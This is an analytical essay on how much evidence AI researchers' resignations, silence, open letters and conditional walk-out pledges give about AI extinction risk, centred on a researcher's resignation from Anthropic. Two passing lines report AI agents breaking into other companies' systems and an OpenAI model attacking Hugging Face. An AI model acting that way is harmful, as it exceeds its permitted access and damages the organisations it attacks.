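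Both versions that described Lynas's conversion made his arguments seem stronger, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. This in turn raised support for genetically modified crops by 0.15 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Changes in his perceived credibility raised support by only 0.01 points, which the researchers treated as no effect, although the margin of error for the longest version narrowly excluded zero. The extra two minutes of explanation made no detectable difference. In a summary by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, where the research took place, Lyons attributed the result to Lynas presenting his old beliefs and then refuting them.

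The study's subtitle, *Strong Arguments, Not Costly Signals*, overstates the findings. More than half of those who saw the plain version also said Lynas had changed his mind, perhaps because they were surprised to see an environmentalist defend these crops. The three groups therefore differed less than the researchers intended. Their measure of argument strength also asked whether each argument "helped me feel confident about GM crops", which is close to the attitude they were trying to explain. Their measure of credibility averaged sincerity and honesty with accuracy and expertise, so it could have missed a gain in sincerity alone.

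The study was also a weak test of sacrifice. Lynas risked his standing among environmentalists, but the excerpts were about his reasons, not anything he had lost. The study is better evidence that people respond to a good account of why someone changed their mind. A researcher who resigns could explain what they used to think about the risk and what changed their view, which would also give outsiders something to check.

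### When a rival questions the motive

People who resign usually explain why, and critics often offer a less flattering explanation. In *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?*, Robison (2021) studied competing explanations like these among American politicians in three preregistered experiments.

In the first, participants read about a state legislator who had voted to cut school funding in their own district. Some read only about the vote. Others also read the legislator's explanation that the change would make funding fairer across the state. A third group read that explanation and a suggestion that the legislator's campaign donors would profit. The suggestion came from local teachers, non-partisan experts or the opposing party. Participants then rated the legislator from 0 to 10.

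The second experiment used a legislator who had cast the deciding vote for higher electricity prices. The third used two real senators. Kirsten Gillibrand had switched to supporting gun control and said meeting the families of victims had changed her mind, while her opponents called the switch opportunism. Bob Corker had switched to supporting a tax cut, and critics pointed out that a provision in it would benefit him financially.

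Robison had four tests because the third experiment included two senators. An explanation alone improved ratings in only two tests, those of the school-funding legislator and Gillibrand. Adding an allegation of an ulterior motive lowered ratings in all four, and in three the politician was rated worse than with no explanation.

In the first two experiments, an allegation did more damage when it came from a credible source, but even an obviously biased source could cancel the benefit of an explanation. When the legislator's opponent in an upcoming election suggested that an electricity company had promised donations, participants rated the legislator about as badly as when they had read no explanation. Allegations also affected members of the politician's own party.

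This reaction is hard to justify if the source would have made the same allegation whether or not it was true. An election rival, for example, is probably as likely to accuse an honest legislator of serving donors as a corrupt one. The accusation then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so readers should keep the opinion they had. The reaction may be easier to justify if the accusation reminded readers of a possibility they had overlooked.

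The results suggest that it is easy to cast doubt on a resigning researcher's explanation, even when it is sincere. A columnist can make some readers doubt a warning by asking whether it helps to sell shares, without proving anything or being especially trusted. The comparison with politicians probably exaggerates this danger, because many people already expect politicians to be self-serving, and fewer are likely to have such a settled view of AI researchers.

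The politicians in Robison's experiments also gave up nothing, so the experiments do not show whether a sacrifice protects an explanation from attack. A sacrifice probably helps most against an allegation it directly contradicts. Coxon's forfeited shares are a good answer to a critic who says he was promoting Anthropic for profit, but not to one who says he wanted fame.

### The response to Coxon

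Coxon's post reached a huge audience before most people could have known about his unvested shares. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, counted 104 million views on the afternoon of September 9. The post had more than 115 million views when Mills reported that evening that Coxon had left before his shares vested. Readers already knew that he had given up his job, but the shares cannot explain the post's early spread.

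A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, perhaps several times to the same person. Some viewers were persuaded, some laughed, and others scrolled past. The view count measures attention, which an alarming claim can attract whether or not anyone believes it.

Press coverage changed once the forfeited shares became known. An early report by Sunil (2026), *Anthropic researcher quits, says AI firms are 'gambling with our lives'*, led with the warning. A day later, NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* opened with the money the researcher gave up, and argued that each time someone gives up real money to say they are scared, the fear becomes harder for others to dismiss.

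NDTV also made the sacrifice look more unusual than the evidence supported. Mills had written that people who left earlier "presumably" waited for their shares to vest. NDTV wrote that most of them had "cashed out their stock first", which states that guess as fact and confuses owning shares with selling them.

Both headlines about the shares called Coxon a whistleblower. The word usually describes someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing, which Coxon had not done. A reader who read only one of them could easily have concluded that he had given up money to reveal a secret.

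Hopkins was more impressed by Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon, made while Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, than by Coxon's sacrifice. That is reasonable if the main doubt is whether Coxon understood the risk after four months at the company, since the lost shares are mainly evidence that he was sincere.

### Polls before and after the resignation

Polls are the obvious way to look for a change in belief, but pollsters asked about extinction in different ways. YouGov asked 20,810 American adults one version of the question in 2023, and MarketingProfs reported 1,110 adults' answers to the same version in late 2024. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*. Two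 more results came out after Coxon resigned, in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | Same question | 36% |
| October 2025 | Very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
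| May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Published September 16, 2026 | Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% |
| Published September 30, 2026 | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

The 63 percent is 10 points higher than the October 2025 figure and 36 points higher than the figure from early summer. Neither rise is a good estimate of Coxon's influence, because the two earlier polls differ by 26 points even though pollsters conducted both before he resigned.

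The wording probably explains much of the variation. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely if it would be terrible enough, and "could" is a weaker claim than "will". The 63 percent seems to come from a Politico poll that Landymore (2026) covered in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes what is apparently the same poll much more mildly, saying that about two-thirds of respondents see a moderate risk.

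In March 2026, 80 percent of respondents told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about AI in general. The figure in September was 73 percent, but that question was about human survival, so the two results don't show that concern fell.

Worry was also growing before September, so some of any increase that month might have happened without Coxon. YouGov had already found more concern about extinction than in March 2025, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey in late June, found that general concern about AI had grown over the years. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 31 to 27 percent in a year.

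Even a sudden increase could have several causes. Hubinger published his estimate of the risk in the same week, and the public had been reading all summer about AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* refers to a "series of warnings" that week, and a poll cannot separate the effect of one warning from that of the others.

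Worry has also grown unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups could read about the same resignations, but whatever alarmed liberals had little overall effect on conservatives. A September 18 to 21 poll in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar divide, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

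People can believe a warning without treating it as urgent. In *The Argument*'s poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. After Coxon's resignation, more than half of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that people wanted to slow it but not stop it. People can hold these opinions about policy because they fear for their jobs, even if they have never heard of Coxon.

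An experiment could isolate the effect of the sacrifice. All participants would read the same warning from the same AI researcher, but each would be randomly assigned to read that the researcher had kept the job, had resigned, or had resigned and forfeited shares. They would then answer separate questions about whether the researcher was sincere and how likely a disaster was. If forfeiting the shares had as large an effect as practising the unpopular habits did in the third solar study, about 150 people in each group would probably be enough to detect it. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would require about 1,600 in each.

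## What many refusals, silence and compensation do to the signal

A company with 1,000 insiders will probably see at least one quit in alarm even if the danger is small. Suppose each insider has a 0.3 percent chance of doing so when the evidence is reassuring. The chance of at least one resignation is then 1 − 0.997^1,000, or about 95 percent. If the evidence is alarming and each insider has a 3 percent chance of quitting, a resignation is practically certain. The likelihood ratio of "somebody quit" is therefore only about 1.05, and the news should raise the probability that the evidence is alarming from 20 percent to about 21 percent.

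With the same two rates, one refusal by an insider chosen at random raised belief to 71 percent, but reporters write about whoever quits.

An outsider who knows how many people quit can learn far more. In this example, with a staff of 1,000, the expected number of resignations is 3 if the evidence is reassuring and 30 if it is alarming. Eleven resignations should lower the outsider's 20 percent belief that the evidence is alarming to about 4 percent, and thirteen should raise it to about 81 percent. A real count would be less decisive, because the calculation assumes that insiders decide independently and that the outsider knows both rates exactly. Three resignations would still be reassuring here, even if the resignation letters were moving.

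Those three resignations would mean something different if they all came from the twenty people who test the company's models for dangerous abilities. Suppose these testers see the evidence first-hand and would quit at ten times the rates of other staff, 30 percent if the evidence is alarming and 3 percent if it is reassuring. Three resignations should then raise belief that the evidence is alarming from 20 to 49 percent, and four should raise it to 93 percent.

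Nobody has published such figures for AI companies. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety since 2023. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces LinkedIn figures that put the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at about 26,000 in July 2026. At 0.3 percent, a workforce of that size would produce 79 alarmed resignations. Fortune counted only notable cases, and many of the 26,000 do no research, so this comparison doesn't show that the true rate is low. A company could supply the missing figure by reporting how many people left each team and how many of them cited safety.

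### When refusals copy one another

Some people refuse because a colleague has just done so, and their refusals provide less new evidence of danger than the first. Suppose a researcher would resign if she put the chance of disaster above 20 percent, and she currently puts it at 15. A colleague she respects resigns, which she considers twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Her estimate rises to 26 percent, and she resigns too. She has behaved sensibly, but an outsider who gives both resignations full weight counts her colleague's evidence twice.

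An early refusal can also make later ones easier without changing anyone's beliefs. By then, journalists are already interested, sympathetic employers are making offers, and nobody has to be the first to offend a manager.

In the earlier example with refusal rates of 30 and 3 percent, a second, independent refusal would raise belief from 71 to 96 percent. If there is a 20 percent chance that the second person follows the first regardless of their own evidence, the second refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 2 instead of 10, and belief reaches only 83 percent. In the extreme case, which economists call an information cascade, people follow earlier choices whatever their own evidence, so further refusals add no information.

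Dates help detect copying. Aidan Clark of OpenAI could not have been following Coxon, because he voiced his doubts a few hours earlier. David Robinson, who left OpenAI within about a month of Coxon's announcement, may have been following Coxon's example, reacting to the same summer of incidents, or carrying out a plan he had made in the spring. A complaint he had written before September would be good evidence that he reached his view independently.

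When experts copy earlier refusals, it affects how accurate they are about the risk more than how sincere they are. The tenth person to resign still gives up a salary and may be just as frightened as the first.

### What silence shows

If a refusal is evidence of danger, staying must be evidence of safety, but it is usually much weaker evidence. Suppose insiders refuse 30 percent of the time when their evidence is alarming and 3 percent of the time when it is reassuring. They then stay 70 and 97 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of 0.72, so learning that one insider has stayed lowers a 20 percent belief in danger only to about 15 percent. If insiders would lose so much by leaving that only 3 percent of alarmed ones and 0.3 percent of reassured ones would do it, the belief falls only to 19.6 percent.

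The silence of many insiders can add little to the silence of one, because colleagues often have the same reason to keep quiet. If twenty insiders at the first pair of rates decided independently and all stayed, belief would fall below a tenth of a percent. But suppose there is an even chance that the company has some hold over its staff that would silence all twenty whatever they had seen. Their silence then lowers belief only to 14 percent, hardly further than one person's did.

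The evidence on how often AI workers suppress their worries is poor. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 percent said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent fear of losing shares or vesting. The headline refers to safety, but the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so the 82 percent would include an engineer who thought a sales demonstration made the product look better than it was. The reasons are more useful than the 82 percent figure because they suggest that the fear of losing shares can keep people quiet inside a company as well as outside it.

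### OpenAI's exit agreements

Silence from former OpenAI employees was once hard to interpret because they could lose money by speaking. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise it for the rest of their lives or to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested shares.

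The effect on the refusal threshold would be large for someone in Daniel Kokotajlo's position, with about 85 percent of the family's wealth at stake. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, where tripling one's wealth gives a *c* of 2, losing 85 percent of it gives a *c* of about 3.5. With *d* + *v* at 10, a former employee who was sure of losing the shares would criticise the company only if they put the chance of disaster above about 35 percent, so someone who put it at 30 percent would say nothing.

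Before May 2024, outsiders did not know that OpenAI's former staff faced a penalty for speaking out. Former employees have no manager to please, so it was reasonable to find their silence mildly reassuring. The secrecy clause made that inference wrong by hiding the reason for the silence. A penalty that everyone knows about does less harm, because outsiders can stop treating silence as reassuring.

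OpenAI changed course within days. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the provision should never have been in its documents. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released them from the ban on criticism unless the ban also bound the company. It also removed the ban from its standard exit papers.

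In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up bans on criticizing them over risks, to let staff report risks anonymously to boards and regulators, and to tolerate public warnings when other channels had failed. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, so they evidently still had reasons for caution.

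Since then, the silence of OpenAI's former staff has been somewhat better evidence, though they are still bound by ordinary confidentiality and may want work from companies that dislike critics. The reform did much less for current employees, who would still lose their unvested shares if they left.

### Insiders who stay and confirm the warning

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, two of the people who stay, said publicly what they believe. Replying to Coxon, Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Stanciuc, he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) adds that he called the risk from current models low.

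Marks stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, he said researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Neither man gave up his job or his shares, so they sacrificed less than Coxon did, and their statements are a weaker signal in that respect. But they took some risk by writing this way weeks before their employer hoped to go public. Roša's suspicion also fits their statements less well than it fits Coxon's, because a company would be unlikely to advertise itself by admitting that it has no plan for controlling its technology.

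Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent may not contain much private information. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 percent when the question was specifically about this happening because people lost control of advanced AI. Most of those researchers had no access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so someone could reach a figure like Hubinger's from public arguments alone. His statement about the missing plan is more informative because it concerns his own department. A company with such a plan could also produce it.

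Their statements also help estimate what other people's silence means. Hubinger comes to work despite his estimate, perhaps because he expects to do more good inside. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, many of his quiet superiors are also concerned and have stayed. Alarmed insiders must then be likely to stay, which brings the likelihood ratio of staying close to 1. Two people's statements are limited evidence for this, and an anonymous staff survey broken down by seniority would be better.

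Coxon prompted both men to write when they did, but after almost a decade in the field, Hubinger probably held these beliefs already.

### The letter of July 2026

Far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter to the US government, and each of them risked far less. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 signatories on July 28, the day the letter appeared. Nolan (2026) reported over 1,200 a day later in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) quoted a count of 1,324 by August 2.

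Signing was safest where the employer agreed with the letter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it. By thezvi's figures, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of July 28, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google, including DeepMind. The gap may reflect what staff at each company know, whom each company hires, or how openly its leaders supported the letter. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories gave no name, which suggests some saw a risk in signing.

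The wording also made the letter easy to sign. It described a "real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, but its only request was for help in building tools to pace that development. As thezvi pointed out with approval, a person could sign without wanting a slowdown now or taking any particular view of the danger. The Decoder noted how little the signatories agreed in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer either to today's security failures or to the end of humanity.

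Many people probably signed because of these compromises. A calm person who favours contingency planning would have signed too, which weakens thezvi's view that the letter shows many employees are terrified. The letter is better evidence that people at rival companies would accept coordination. Kokotajlo seems to have read it this way, since after the letter appeared he became more optimistic about how the world would handle AI.

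Burnout or a wish for fame could explain one resignation, but not 1,300 signatures. Shared influences are harder to rule out, because the signatories reacted to the same text in the same week, just after the news that an OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face. The signatories include chief scientists and heads of safety, but also recruiters, sales staff and a content producer, whose opinions of the technical risk deserve less weight.

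Coxon, Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith all signed the letter. An outsider should therefore not count the letter, the resignation and Hubinger's reply as fully separate signals, since they come partly from the same people. Coxon's later sacrifice did add information. His signature in July looked the same as those of colleagues who stayed, and nobody could have told from it that he would give up his shares six weeks later.

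### Making it cheaper to warn

Legal protection, legal funds and money for people who leave lower *c*, the cost of refusing or speaking out. More people then warn, and those who do are less worried on average than before.

Suppose each insider on a team of ten has a 3 percent chance of giving a warning if the evidence is alarming and a 0.3 percent chance if it is reassuring. A new law raises these chances to 10 and 2 percent. The table shows the effect on an outsider who initially believes there is a 20 percent chance that the evidence is alarming.

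| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one warning if the evidence is alarming | 26% | 65% |
| Chance of at least one warning if it is reassuring | 3% | 18% |
| Belief after at least one warning | 69% | 47% |
| Belief if all ten stay silent | 16% | 10% |

The law makes a warning less convincing and leads to more false alarms, but it also makes the public much less likely to miss a real danger. Silence becomes more reassuring, because people who could have spoken with little to lose chose not to.

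Evidence that others can check can more than make up for the lost credibility. Suppose a protected insider hands a regulator a document, and the regulator's inquiry supports the concern 90 percent of the time if the evidence is alarming and 10 percent of the time if it is not. A supportive finding then raises belief from 47 to 89 percent, even if the insider sacrificed nothing. Belief reached only 69 percent after a warning that involved more sacrifice but no documents.

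California has had a law of this kind since January 1, 2026. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act forbids AI developers to punish or contractually silence certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

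The Act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon trained models, so the Act probably would not have protected him, and it does not cover a post on X. His warning was also mainly a forecast about an industry, which is hard to present as a specific danger or a breach. The law helps most with warnings about facts, which lose the least credibility when giving them carries less personal risk.

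The EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for reports about AI companies in November 2025, and EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would go further than California's law. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger even if the danger breaks no law, and employers could not make staff sign that protection away.

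Non-profits offer AI workers other kinds of help. The AI Whistleblower Initiative set up Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders question independent experts without revealing confidential material. This may make warnings more accurate, since someone who has misread a test result can find out before resigning over it. Psst, another non-profit, lets technology workers deposit information in an encrypted "safe". Its lawyers can look for matching deposits, so workers need not come forward alone. Two separate deposits are also better evidence than two resignations in the same week, because the second depositor has not seen what the first one did.

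A fund that pays legal bills spends money only when a company takes legal action against someone, so it offers nothing to a person who merely wants to leave. Paying everyone who quits would attract such people and weaken the signal, as fame or a better job would. A fund that repaid researchers for their forfeited shares would therefore remove much of what made Coxon's resignation persuasive. It might still be worth having if the aim were to deprive companies of labour, or to help people with important facts who could not otherwise afford to leave.

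Payments do less damage to the signal if they depend on the warning being right. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. A person with evidence of fraud can expect far more from such a reward than a person without it, so the reward attracts informed people rather than everybody. This method suits warnings about false statements to investors, but it cannot reward someone for correctly predicting human extinction.

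### Pledging to leave if others do

Some worried people stay at work because they fear acting alone, and a conditional pledge removes that fear. The walk-out pledge in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* would take effect only if at least *N* employees of each leading company signed. The paper leaves *N* and the length of the walk-out open, and proposes a survey to find out which values researchers would accept.

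A refusal takes effect immediately, whereas a pledge to walk out costs almost nothing unless enough people join. If signatories believe the pledge has a 5 percent chance of taking effect, and walking out would cost each of them two years' salary, the expected cost of signing is a tenth of a year's salary.

The pledge can be informative even if its cost is small. Let *q* be the chance that it takes effect. If walking out has the same costs and benefits as refusing alone, signing is worth *q* × [*p*(*d* + *v*) − *c*], which is positive only if *p* is above *c*/(*d* + *v*). This is the same 20 percent threshold as for refusing alone, and it doesn't depend on *q*. Someone who sees no danger would still expect to lose by signing, though only a little.

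The trouble is that a small private benefit can outweigh a small bet. Suppose that signing also brings approval from friends, worth *b*. A researcher signs if

*q* × [*p*(*d* + *v*) − *c*] + *b* > 0

With *q* at 5 percent and *b* worth a tenth of a year's salary, the threshold falls to zero and everybody signs. If *q* is 50 percent, the same approval lowers the threshold only from 20 to 18 percent. Outsiders may therefore learn little more from the first few hundred signatures on such a pledge than from signatures on a letter, but they learn much more from those added when the total is close to *N*. Paying people to sign makes early signatures even less informative. In 1998, Alex Tabarrok proposed a general contract that compensates signers if too few others join. It is a clever way to gather signatures, but a sponsor who promised signers $500 if a walk-out failed would attract engineers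 who expected it to fail.

Keeping names secret, as the proposal intends, would reduce *b*, since nobody can admire an anonymous signatory. It would also make the promise easier to break.

A pledge can bring in people who would stay silent under the ordinary refusal model. The fatalistic colleagues whom Coxon described see little point in resigning alone, but a walk-out at every company at once might slow the race, which raises *v* for them. A joint walk-out also weakens the argument that someone less careful would replace anyone who leaves. If these people sign, outsiders learn about a kind of worry that individual resignations cannot show.

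A pledge that people carried out would be stronger evidence than the same number of scattered resignations. The participants would range from rich founders to new graduates in debt, would differ in how much they like the work, and would come from competing companies, so a critic would need a different discreditable motive for each group. Because the pledge requires *N* people from every company, one company's unusual culture could not produce the result alone. Copying would still be a problem, because a published total encourages people to join a cause that looks likely to succeed.

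If hardly anyone signed, that would be weak evidence that researchers are unworried. Many researchers at American companies are foreign citizens, and those on H-1B work visas generally have 60 days to find another sponsor if they lose their jobs. Staff in China might face pressure from the government as well as their employers. Others may doubt that anyone can verify their employment without exposing them, a problem the proposal does not solve.

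Even a large number of signatures would not show how many signatories would keep their word. If 1,000 people signed and the condition were met, the number who then stopped working would be much better evidence than the 1,000 signatures.
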